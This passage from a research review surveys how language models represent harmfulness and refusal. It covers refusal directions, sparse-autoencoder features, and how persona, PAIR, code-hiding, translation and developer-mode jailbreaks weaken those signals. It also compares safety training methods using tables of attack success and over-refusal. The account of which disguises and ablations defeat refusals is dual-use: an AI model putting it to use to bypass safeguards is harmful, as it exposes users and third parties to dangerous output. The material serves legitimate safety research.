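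The second half of that result is ambiguous, because "No" also often appears in refusals. A reader commenting on a LessWrong post about the paper argued that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may trigger words with the meaning of refusal, and that it is unclear whether models have a deeper concept of declining. A test with a request to make a bomb supports their reply. When asked whether the request could cause harm, the model changed its answer from "Certainly" to "No" after the refusal direction was added, so the direction produced a refusing word even where it was the wrong answer. Subtracting the harmfulness direction also produced "No", as expected if that direction affects the judgement of harm.

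Fine-tuning can change a model's refusal signal while leaving its harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues found this in models deliberately retrained to accept harmful requests, which still represented harm but no longer refused because of it.

### Harm signals specific to a topic

Models also represent harmfulness with more than one signal. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separates a general harm signal from signals specific to 11 categories, such as hate, malware and fraud. It uses closely matched pairs of prompts, such as one about growing illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and one about growing heirloom tomatoes there. Matching the prompts removes much of the difference in topic and style that could have influenced the original refusal direction.

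Each category's average difference gave a vector v_c, and pairs drawn from all the categories gave a general vector v_g. The researchers then applied the same projection as before:

ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c·v̂_g)v̂_g.

The remainder, ṽ_c, distinguishes that category from harm in general. They added it to harmless requests in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how often the model said that the request could cause harm and how often it refused.

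In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate category's remainder raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but led the model to refuse only 1.0% of the requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by just 5.1 points but led to 7.1% refusals. In all three models, categories that raised harm judgements more tended to cause more refusals, though one can change a lot while the other barely changes. The ranking of categories by harm judgements was nearly the same in every model (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97), while the ranking by refusals was less consistent (0.59 to 0.80). Perhaps models learn similar ideas of harm from similar text, while the link to refusal depends more on each developer's training.

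Signals for hate and adult content had the largest effects on harm judgements in all three models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording requests in the past tense bypassed refusals less often when the requests concerned harassment or sexual content, so strong topic-specific signals may have helped to preserve those refusals. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and Park and colleagues added artificial signals to harmless prompts instead of rewording harmful ones. Park and colleagues also found that a remainder perpendicular to general harm at one layer usually strengthened the general signal in later layers, further evidence that perpendicular signals are not necessarily independent.

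### What disguised wording weakens

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) measured recognition and refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to see which of the two a disguised request disrupts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, such as drugs or apologies.

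Yeo and colleagues looked for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harm. They classed features that affected refusal in every category as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features. Setting the harm features to negative values reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while doing the same to random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. Harm features therefore help activate refusal features, as a two-step account predicts.

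The researchers then took disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which was also the source of the 47 training prompts in the distance experiment, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the harm explicit. They analysed the pairs in which the model refused the explicit version. The table shows how much weaker the features were in the disguised version.

| Model and outcome of the disguised prompt | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
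|---|---|---|
| Gemma, answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, refused | 10% | 5% |

When the disguise worked, both harm and refusal features weakened, and the refusal features weakened more. These pairs were chosen because the refusal had disappeared, so a large fall in refusal features is expected, and the harm features are more informative. In Llama, the harm features fell by only 10%, which suggests that the model still detected most of the harm. In Gemma, they fell by about half, mainly at the chat format's closing tokens, where refusal forms. But Gemma also kept refusing some disguised prompts after a 30% fall in harm features, so a weaker harm signal does not always stop the model from refusing.

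These figures cover only part of what the models represent, because Yeo and colleagues selected their features from among those closest to the refusal direction and could have missed harm features elsewhere. In one Gemma example, adding a word that labelled the request as fiction sharply reduced the activity of the refusal features. Also suppressing the harm features then had much less effect, as if the label had already had the same effect. A mechanism like this could let the village novel through, but this is a single example.

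### Different rewordings fail at different steps

*HARC* compared three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by measuring the harmfulness and refusal directions late in the network, before the model had written anything. Prompts that asked the model to adopt an unrestricted persona kept the harmfulness signal but suppressed the refusal signal. Requests hidden in program code suppressed both. Prompts from PAIR, which repeatedly rewords a request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and the model still answered them. The PAIR result is hard to explain if a single direction determines whether the model refuses, and easier to explain if several directions contribute.

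The harm signal often returned once the model began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, persona and PAIR prompts produced strong signals for both harmfulness and refusal, similar to those for ordinary harmful text. By then, the model had usually committed to answering, so the paper's training method strengthens both signals in the reply as well as in the prompt.

Persuasive wording also seems to get past Qwen2's refusals without removing its internal signal that a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal, taken at the end of the request, and tested it on persuasive prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. The detector identified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

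Averages over many prompts can hide differences between individual failures. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead asked what would restore the refusal for one particular prompt. They started with a harmful request that the model refused and a disguised version that it answered. At one token of the disguised version, they changed the hidden state along one feature v (scaled to length 1) to match the original request:

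h′ = h − (h·v)v + (h₀·v)v.

Here h₀ is the hidden state at the corresponding token of the original. The first two terms are the projection that Arditi and colleagues used, which sets the component to zero, and the third adds the original's component. The method picks the change that should bring the model's first output token closest to the refusal, applies it and repeats.

At the layers where the method worked well, refusal returned after an average of six to eight changes in Llama-3.1-8B, nine in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen3-8B and twelve in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier steering methods altered every token of the prompt, often 50 to 200 of them. In Llama's early layers, most of the selected changes were to tokens in the user's request, while in the middle layers most were to the closing tokens and punctuation. This fits the order Zhao and colleagues proposed, in which the model represents harmfulness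 in the request and then forms the refusal.

In one case, a prompt claimed that the model was in developer mode, and two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests, at the closing token that introduces the model's reply. The other weakened a feature that usually responds to requests for computer code. The developer-mode claim had apparently made the request look less harmful and more like a programming task. At an earlier layer, restoring refusal took five changes, and some of the features had no clear connection to harm, so explanations of this kind are not always easy to interpret.

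Kumar and Ahuja usually counted a refusal as restored when the first output token matched that of the original refusal. This shortcut can affect the counts, because a reply can begin with "I cannot" and still give the harmful answer. For 10.0% of the eligible pairs in Llama and 5.5% in Gemma 2, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word, so the shortcut could not distinguish them. The method also worked about as well when the researchers matched tokens in the two prompts at random. Many tokens of the plain request may therefore carry the same missing signal, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to one word.

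### Translation as a test of recognition

Translation is an extreme kind of paraphrase because it changes nearly every word of a request but keeps its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful requests from English into 13 other languages. Removing a refusal direction computed from English prompts greatly increased harmful compliance in all of them. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked in the other languages, usually raising compliance to near or above 90%. Adding the directions reduced compliance across languages.

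Even before any intervention, refusals failed more often in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Because the refusal direction is shared across languages, the study attributes these failures to an earlier step, in which the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English. The harmful prompts that the model complied with lay between the harmful and harmless groups in its internal representations.

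The study's measure of separation only partly supports this. Llama scores 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba, where higher means better separated. Yet it refused far less often in Yoruba than in German, despite its higher score there. Poor separation may contribute to failures in other languages, but this score doesn't predict how often they occur. A model's weak grasp of Yoruba, or a lack of Yoruba in its refusal training, could matter more.

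### Recognition or the link to refusal

Rewording a request can weaken the model's recognition of harm or the link from recognition to refusal, depending on the type of rewording. Personas and persuasion mainly weaken the link, since they leave much of the harm signal in place. Hiding a request in code weakens recognition itself, as did Li and colleagues' artificial rewriting. Translation into a language where the model is weak may do the same. The elaborate disguises in WildJailbreak affect both steps, though in Llama they seem to weaken the link much more.

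For requests reworded in the past tense, the evidence points to the link, but less firmly. Klerings and colleagues' classifier and the summaries of o1's reasoning both suggest that models still detect harm in reworded requests, but a model may not use a signal that a classifier can read.

This distinction changes the likely effect of further training. If a model already represents the harm in a paraphrase, a few examples may be enough to connect that representation to refusal, as may have happened with past-tense requests. If the model doesn't represent the harm, the same training could teach it to refuse prompts because of their style instead.

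### Refusals that turn into deflections

Experiments that remove a direction or a set of features can also make the loss of refusal look larger than it is. A model may stop using refusal phrases but still deflect the request, and a search for stock phrases would not count that reply as a refusal.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect in Gemma-2-9B. They used harmful requests and "self-reference" requests, which ask the model to reveal things such as its hidden instructions. For each type, they found a direction that separated those requests from ordinary questions, then removed the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely associated with that direction at one layer. The table compares the phrase-based refusal rate with GPT-4o mini's classifications of the replies as refusals, deflections or neither. All figures are percentages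 of 20 prompts.

| Requests | Refusals by phrases | Refusals by GPT-4o mini | Deflections | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference, before | 100 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Self-reference, after | 35 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful, before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, after | 55 | 70 | 5 | 25 |

By the phrase count, the model stopped refusing 65% of the self-reference requests, but GPT-4o mini classified 90% of the replies as refusals or deflections. Average compliance, rated separately on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, and the confidence interval included zero. The phrase count had counted the original deflections as refusals, so it mostly recorded a change in wording.

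The removal had a more serious effect on replies to harmful requests. A quarter of them were neither refusals nor deflections, and the compliance score rose by 0.85, with an interval that excluded zero. The phrase count still overstated the fall in refusals, putting it at 45 points, compared with 30 according to GPT-4o mini. These percentages are rough because they come from one model and 20 prompts per type, but they show that the phrase count's error can be large and can differ between types of request.

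Khindkar and Povarova also changed the wording of refusals without removing them. They computed a difference-in-means direction from harmful and ordinary prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had, and added it while the model processed self-reference requests. The model still refused more than 80% of them, but its replies warned of harm and illegality instead of describing the limits of a language model. Safety-related wording rose from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. Part of this increase came from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which were among the phrases counted.

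The refusal direction affects how a model refuses as well as whether it does, so a fall in refusal phrases is weak evidence on its own that the model has stopped refusing. Arditi and colleagues partly guarded against this by also using a safety model to check replies for harmful content, but Yeo and colleagues found that a later version of that safety model often gave low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant replies.

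## How the training method changes the way a model refuses

Most of the models in the direction-removal experiments were finished chat models, whose developers had combined several kinds of training, so the experiments couldn't show how the choice of training method affects the way a model refuses. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave an early detailed account of this effect in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained tiny models on an invented language, which let them control every example.

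### A toy language with harmful requests

Every request in the toy language combines operators, which name a task, with operands, which the task acts on. In English, "design" would be an operator and "bomb" an operand. Neither word alone makes a request harmful, since designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless. In the toy language, the operands are strings of 15 to 25 symbols, and each operator is a rule for replacing every symbol with another. Whether an operator is harmful depends on the kind of string it acts on. To refuse, a model outputs a "null" symbol in place of each symbol of the answer.

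Jain and colleagues compared three methods of training models to refuse harmful instructions while still following the rest: supervised refusal training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and unlearning. Unlearning rewards the refusal and also penalises the harmful answer. The models had six layers and about 3 million parameters, and had first been trained to follow all instructions.

The language also allows exact paraphrase. Two of its 12 operators duplicate two others but never appear in the refusal training. Substituting one of them for its equivalent in a harmful request changes the wording but not the task, and the models had already learned both versions. After refusal training, every model output null symbols for ordinary harmful requests with at least 99.6% accuracy. When a harmful request contained one of the operators omitted from refusal training, the models carried out the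 task with 92.3% to 100% accuracy.

Some of these figures exaggerate the effect of the rewording. The supervised models supposedly refused nearly all of the original harmful requests, yet they scored 51.6% and 72.8% for carrying them out, depending on the learning rate. The two results can't both describe freely written replies. For the scores on carrying out requests, the model probably saw the correct answer up to each point and only had to predict the next symbol. The difference between original and reworded requests is clearest for unlearning at the higher learning rate, where the score rose from 5.0% to 98.5%.

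### What the weight update responds to

To see what had changed, Jain and colleagues examined the weight update ΔW in the first matrix of the MLP, mainly in the last two layers. Any matrix is a sum of simple terms, so for an input a the update adds

ΔW a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ·a) uᵢ.

Each vᵢ is a direction in the input that triggers the update, each uᵢ is the direction the update adds to the output, and σᵢ sets the strength. Harmful requests had large components along the main vᵢ, while harmless ones had almost none. The uᵢ pointed mostly in directions that the old matrix W could not produce from any input. The paper's abstract describes this as moving harmful inputs into the null space of the weights, or more precisely, the null space of the transposed matrix Wᵀ.

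Suppose each input and output had only two numbers. The old matrix W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it keeps the first number and always outputs zero for the second. Refusal training adds a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2).

| Request | Input | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Harmful | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Harmful, reworded | (3, 0.1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0.2) |

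Before training, this layer gives all three requests the same output. Afterwards, its output for the plainly harmful request has a large second number, which later layers can use to trigger a refusal. The reworded request barely activates the update, so its output is almost the same as a harmless request's.

The evidence that the update responds selectively to harmful inputs is stronger than the evidence about the null space. The real matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its possible outputs fill at most a quarter of the 768 dimensions, and even a random direction would have about 87% of its length in the null space. The informative comparison is with ordinary instruction training, whose updates lay noticeably less in that space. Jain and colleagues also found a large null-space component in Llama-2 7B, but they had to compare the chat model with the pre-trained one because Meta had not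 released the version in between. That ΔW combines instruction training with refusal training, so there is no separate instruction-training baseline to compare it with.

The toy model's hidden states separated into harmful and harmless clusters, mostly in the deeper layers. The same clusters appeared in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. After DPO at the higher learning rate, a single direction accounted for over 62% of the spread of the toy model's harmful cluster on the paper's measure, compared with 12% for the harmless cluster. This may help explain why removing one direction from a chat model can have such a large effect.

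### Turning the update up and down

A researcher can also ablate a weight update by degrees. Jain and colleagues set the weights to

W(α) = W + αΔW

and varied α from 0, which removes the update, through 1, which restores the trained model, to 1.5, which exaggerates it. The harmful and harmless clusters moved further apart as α increased. The same happened between pre-trained Llama-2 7B and its chat version.

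Multiplying the fine-tuning weight update ΔW by a factor α greater than 1 made the supervised toy models more resistant to reworded requests, with little loss of performance on harmless ones. It brought no such benefit for DPO or unlearning. Adding the ΔW from a stronger method to the supervised model also helped. Supervised training had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. Because α scales the whole update, the experiment can't show which part of ΔW makes the model more resistant.

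Requests that got past the refusals had hidden states close to those of harmless requests, and ΔW responded to them only weakly. This is supported by a graded test in which the researchers attached one to ten optimised vectors to a harmful request. Each increase in the number of vectors brought the request's hidden states closer to the harmless cluster. In the earlier equation for paraphrases, this means that rewording moved the hidden states to a region where the update had little effect. Nothing suggests that the update had its usual effect and the rewording then cancelled it.

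This explanation may not fully apply to real language. An unseen operator in the toy language shares nothing visible with its synonym, whereas "scare" and "frighten" appear in similar contexts throughout a real model's training data. The analysis also covered only the rewordings that succeeded, so it was likely to find hidden states that resembled those of harmless requests. A stronger test would add the missing effect of ΔW back to a reworded request and check whether the model then refused.

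### Imitation, reasoning and preferences

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on full-sized models, applying each to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Plain supervised training used requests and responses. Reasoning-augmented training added an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why each request was safe or harmful. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation of the preferred response with a penalty on the rejected one. Unlike DPO, it needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

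The table shows harmful compliance on 2,000 elaborate prompts from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which included direct requests and requests disguised in six ways. It also shows over-refusal on 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe requests that resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
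| Llama, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, base | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
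| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

After plain supervised training, the models answered between 35% and 48% of the WildJailbreak prompts and refused between 36% and 62% of the safe ones. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in every model and sharply reduced compliance on StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma, but it made little difference on WildJailbreak. ORPO had the lowest harmful compliance throughout, although a summary in the paper's appendix says the reasoning method reduced it most. But in Gemma, ORPO had an over-refusal rate of 31.6%, compared with 0.8% for the reasoning method.

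The training data was only partly fixed across methods, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as fixed. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO requires a rejected response for every prompt, so it used a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails, apparently without the Alpaca instructions. Some of ORPO's advantage could therefore come from a larger share of safety data. The mix of training data can greatly affect how often a model refuses. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that two Llama models fine-tuned only on refusals then refused at least 92% of harmless prompts in each of the five categories tested.

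### Different directions and different components

For each trained model, Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, the directions from supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented training. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually through the layers with reasoning-augmented training, but peaked between about layers 22 and 30 with the other two methods.

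Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning gives a model a distinct way of computing refusals. A simpler possibility is that a direction measured at the end of the prompt could look different partly because the model's next words are different. The Gemma and Qwen models trained this way write out their reasoning before they answer, so at that point they are about to start an explanation, and the refusal comes later. Measuring the direction again at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, would help to separate the two explanations.

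The researchers then looked for the MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step) that mattered most to refusal. While a model processed a harmful prompt, they replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt and measured the change in the model's preference for a refusing word over a complying one. They expressed this change as a score, where 1 means the swap produced the full difference between the two prompts and 0 means it had no effect. A positive score means the component supports refusal, and a negative score means it works against refusal.

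In Llama, the largest effect after supervised training came from one attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33). After training with reasoning, an MLP in layer 31 dominated and supported refusal (+0.90). ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, supervised training and ORPO produced many components of similar importance, from +0.24 to +0.47, while training with reasoning produced a few influential MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most under all three methods. With ORPO, for example, the strongest MLP scored +0.48 and the strongest attention head +0.19.

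These results are good evidence that the training method changes which components a model relies on, but weaker evidence that reasoning-based refusals share a mechanism across models. The dominant MLP supported refusal in Llama but opposed it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36). Each combination of model and method also had only one training run, so some of the differences may be chance. Results varied even when the researchers ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice, with 18 of 256 harmless prompts changing from refusal to compliance.

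Training can also change how strongly a model responds to an existing refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took a refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and added it to two fine-tuned versions. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning refused 85% of inputs, more than the base model did with the same addition. The direction worked less well in Meta's chat version, which the paper tentatively attributes to DPO.

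### Which disguises succeed

The StrongREJECT results also differed by type of disguise, though each type had only 60 prompts. After supervised training, Llama answered 65% of the role-play prompts and 56.7% of those that pressed it to begin its reply helpfully. Gemma answered roughly 50% to 60% of similar prompts. Training with reasoning cut these rates to about 20% or less, and ORPO brought them close to zero. Qwen resisted this kind of framing better but was weak against altered spelling. With ORPO, it still answered 11 of the 60 requests with the vowels removed (18.3%), out of about 16 prompts that succeeded across all seven types.

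Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models that rely on attention heads to refuse are easier to mislead with a new frame, because those heads are sensitive to particular words, and that Qwen's reliance on MLPs leaves it open to encoded text. The evidence is a correlation across nine trained models, and Gemma fits it poorly. Supervised training and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over Gemma's components, yet the supervised model answered more than half of some types of framed prompt and the ORPO model answered none. Qwen's weakness also predates its refusal training, since the base model answered over 70% of the encoded requests. Qwen may just be better at reading such text, as GPT-4 was with Base64. To test the proposed link, researchers could intervene on the suspected heads while a model processes a role-play prompt and see whether refusal returns.

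### Training with the refusal direction removed

If refusal depends too heavily on one direction in a model's hidden states, a developer could remove that direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, after studying prompts that had bypassed refusals in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Four quite different attacks had all shifted the hidden states away from the refusal direction. Resetting only the component along that direction to its average value for the original harmful requests made most of the attacks fail.

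They measured the direction at the end of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness signal separate from refusal. The attacks may therefore have weakened the models' recognition of harm, as *HARC* found for prompts from PAIR, the automated rewording attack.

The training used 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations, plus 150 safe prompts from XSTest. On a random share of the harmful examples, the method removed the refusal direction from the hidden states while the model learned to produce the refusal. The method recomputed this direction every four steps because training kept changing the direction. The finished models run without this removal.

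Yu and colleagues also trained each model on the same data without removing the refusal direction, so the comparison is a clean training-time ablation. The table shows the percentage of harmful compliance for direct requests, PAIR, optimised strings, and direct requests with the refusal direction removed. The last column shows the percentage of over-refusal on 100 XSTest prompts.

| Model and training | Direct | PAIR | Optimised strings | Direction removed | Over-refusal |
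|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 10.4 | 29.9 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama, refusal training | 4.9 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 50.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama, with removal | 7.6 | 11.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral, original | 41.1 | 69.7 | 63.5 | 85.6 | 7.6 |
| Mistral, refusal training | 13.5 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 11.6 |
| Mistral, with removal | 5.8 | 21.8 | 16.6 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemma, original | 28.7 | 38.4 | 61.4 | 92.8 | 10.8 |
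| Gemma, refusal training | 5.1 | 29.5 | 54.7 | 44.2 | 11.6 |
| Gemma, with removal | 5.2 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 18.8 | 11.3 |

Ordinary refusal training barely changed how often Llama complied with PAIR's reworded requests, while training on the same examples with the direction removed cut compliance by more than half. The other two models also became much more resistant to these requests when trained with removal than with ordinary refusal training. Training with removal caused no more over-refusal than ordinary refusal training.

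The over-refusal figures are less reliable than they look. Yu and colleagues measured over-refusal with three models that judge whether a reply is harmful, and such judges can miss refusals of safe prompts. Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar judge, Llama Guard 3, on their Gemma ORPO model. It detected 0.8% over-refusal, while a phrase search found 31.6%. The training data also included 150 examples from XSTest, so the models had practised on the same kind of prompt as the test.

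In the examples Yu and colleagues show of attacks that still worked on the retrained Llama, the direction had been removed and optimised strings had pushed the model into replying in Italian or very colloquial English. The researchers suggest computing the direction from more varied language. A few examples can't establish why these attacks worked, but they fit the wider pattern of refusals failing in forms of text that the safety data did not cover.

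### Removing every direction found so far

A model trained this way could still come to rely on a single new direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by repeating the process. In each of ten rounds, they searched for a direction that controlled refusal, added it to a list, and trained the model to refuse with everything on the list removed. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the listed directions, the removal is

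h′ = h − QQᵀh.

With one direction, this is the projection that Arditi and colleagues used. On harmless prompts, Coalson and Hong removed nothing and trained the model to keep its original output probabilities.

In the finished Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions together raised harmful compliance only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each training round removed only the newest direction, and removing that version's ten directions together raised compliance to 97%. The comparison version had learned several directions that affected refusal, but they did not work as independent backups. This is good evidence that removing the earlier directions along with the newest one during training matters. The 1% figure is less surprising than it seems, because the last round had trained the model to refuse with exactly those ten directions missing. It also doesn't rule out some other direction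 whose removal would disable refusal.

The model also probably has fewer than ten working routes to refusal, since only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts. PAIR weakened the first two by more than half and the next three by 25% to 45%, leaving some of the signal in place. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't describe.

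Across five models and six attacks, average harmful compliance was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training methods. Against PAIR, it was at most 4.0% in any model, compared with 11.0% to 32.0% in the original models. Over-refusal offsets part of these gains. The paper's headline figure of 88.5% compliance with harmless prompts averages XSTest with ordinary Alpaca instructions, which models seldom refuse, so the next table shows over-refusal on XSTest alone, in per cent.

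| Model | Original | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 28 | 54 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 6 | 4 |

The average rose from 7.6% to 20.4%. The test had only 50 prompts, so each counts for two percentage points, but the increases for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 9B are too large to dismiss. The other training methods did worse, with averages of about 39% to 54%. The weight the objective gives to harmless prompts clearly affects the results. In Gemma-2 2B, giving them no weight reduced compliance with harmless prompts to 40.8%, while doubling the usual weight raised it to 94.5% and increased compliance with harmful prompts only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

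XSTest's harmless prompts are also plainly worded, like those in the 47-prompt experiment, so they can't show whether a model refuses requests just because they are written in an elaborate style. Testing the retrained models on harmless stories and role play, the harmless prompts most relevant to paraphrase, would show this.

### How refusal changes during adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to new attacks as it learns. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one such method, R2D2, through 500 training steps on Mistral-7B. R2D2 keeps updating a pool of optimised attack strings and trains the model to refuse them. A model trained this way was among those that failed to refuse past-tense requests.

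Lan and colleagues measured compliance with a fixed set of attacks at several points in training. At three of those points, they also measured compliance with new attacks optimised against the current model. They also looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's output on safe prompts. The "helpful" column is the share of 60 harmless prompts that received a clearly helpful answer. All figures are percentages except the steps and layers.

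| Step | Compliance, fixed attacks | Compliance, new attacks | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Helpful | Layer of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | – | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 23 |
| 100 | 0 | – | 100 | – | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 | 15 | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 25 | 0 |

The early checkpoints resisted every attack because they refused everything, including all the safe prompts used to check for over-refusal. As the model began to answer safe prompts again, the attacks started to work. At step 500, it still refused more than a fifth of the safe prompts, yet new attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time. No checkpoint both rarely complied with harmful requests and gave useful answers.

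Between steps 100 and 250, the best direction moved from layer 24 to layer 0, the first layer. Late-layer directions could still distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones, but removing them may have disturbed the model's other output too much to pass the test, so the whole refusal computation did not necessarily move to layer 0. The new best direction also controlled refusal less strongly, scoring about 1.1 compared with 1.9 earlier. Lan and colleagues found no sign that the training had added further independent directions, a change Coalson and Hong had tried to make deliberately.

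Removing the best direction at step 500 made the model refuse more, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues saw in ordinary chat models. Compliance with the fixed attacks fell from 25.0% to 0.3%. Removing a three-dimensional set of directions from the same layer reduced compliance to zero, but also raised over-refusal from 22.8% to 96.8% and cut clearly helpful answers from 25% to 3%. At step 50, removing three directions stopped the model from refusing any safe prompt, but all its answers to the harmless prompts were then empty or nonsensical, so counting refusals alone would wrongly suggest that over-refusal had been completely cured.

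The experiment used one model and one random seed, and did not include a comparison with ordinary refusal training. The only other run fine-tuned the same model on general chat data. In that run, the best direction had moved to the first layer by step 50, and the model complied with about half of the fixed attacks. The move therefore doesn't require adversarial training and doesn't make a model robust. It may be a common effect of continued fine-tuning, which a run on plain harmful requests and refusals could test.

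## Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning and learned embedding changes

After choosing the data and objective for refusal training, a developer must still decide whether to train all the weights, a low-rank adapter or a module that edits hidden states. Mou and colleagues compared the first two in detail. Their full-weight DPO runs on Mistral and Llama, discussed earlier, produced models that had largely stopped giving usable answers, but adapters avoided most of that damage.

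The safety data were about 4,000 jailbreak prompts using 15 kinds of attack, each paired with a safe response. Mou and colleagues trained all the weights on the safety data alone, all the weights on the safety data plus 12,000 ordinary instructions, and an adapter on the safety data alone. The table gives the results of supervised refusal training. Harmful compliance is the percentage of prompts the model answered from WildJailbreak, a different collection from the one used for training. The other columns are scores out of 100.

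| Model and training | Harmful compliance | MMLU | Competition maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Qwen, full, safety data | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| Qwen, full, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| Qwen, adapter, safety data | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| Llama, full, safety data | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
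| Llama, full, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| Llama, adapter, safety data | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| Mistral, full, safety data | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| Mistral, full, mixed data | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.85 |
| Mistral, adapter, safety data | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |

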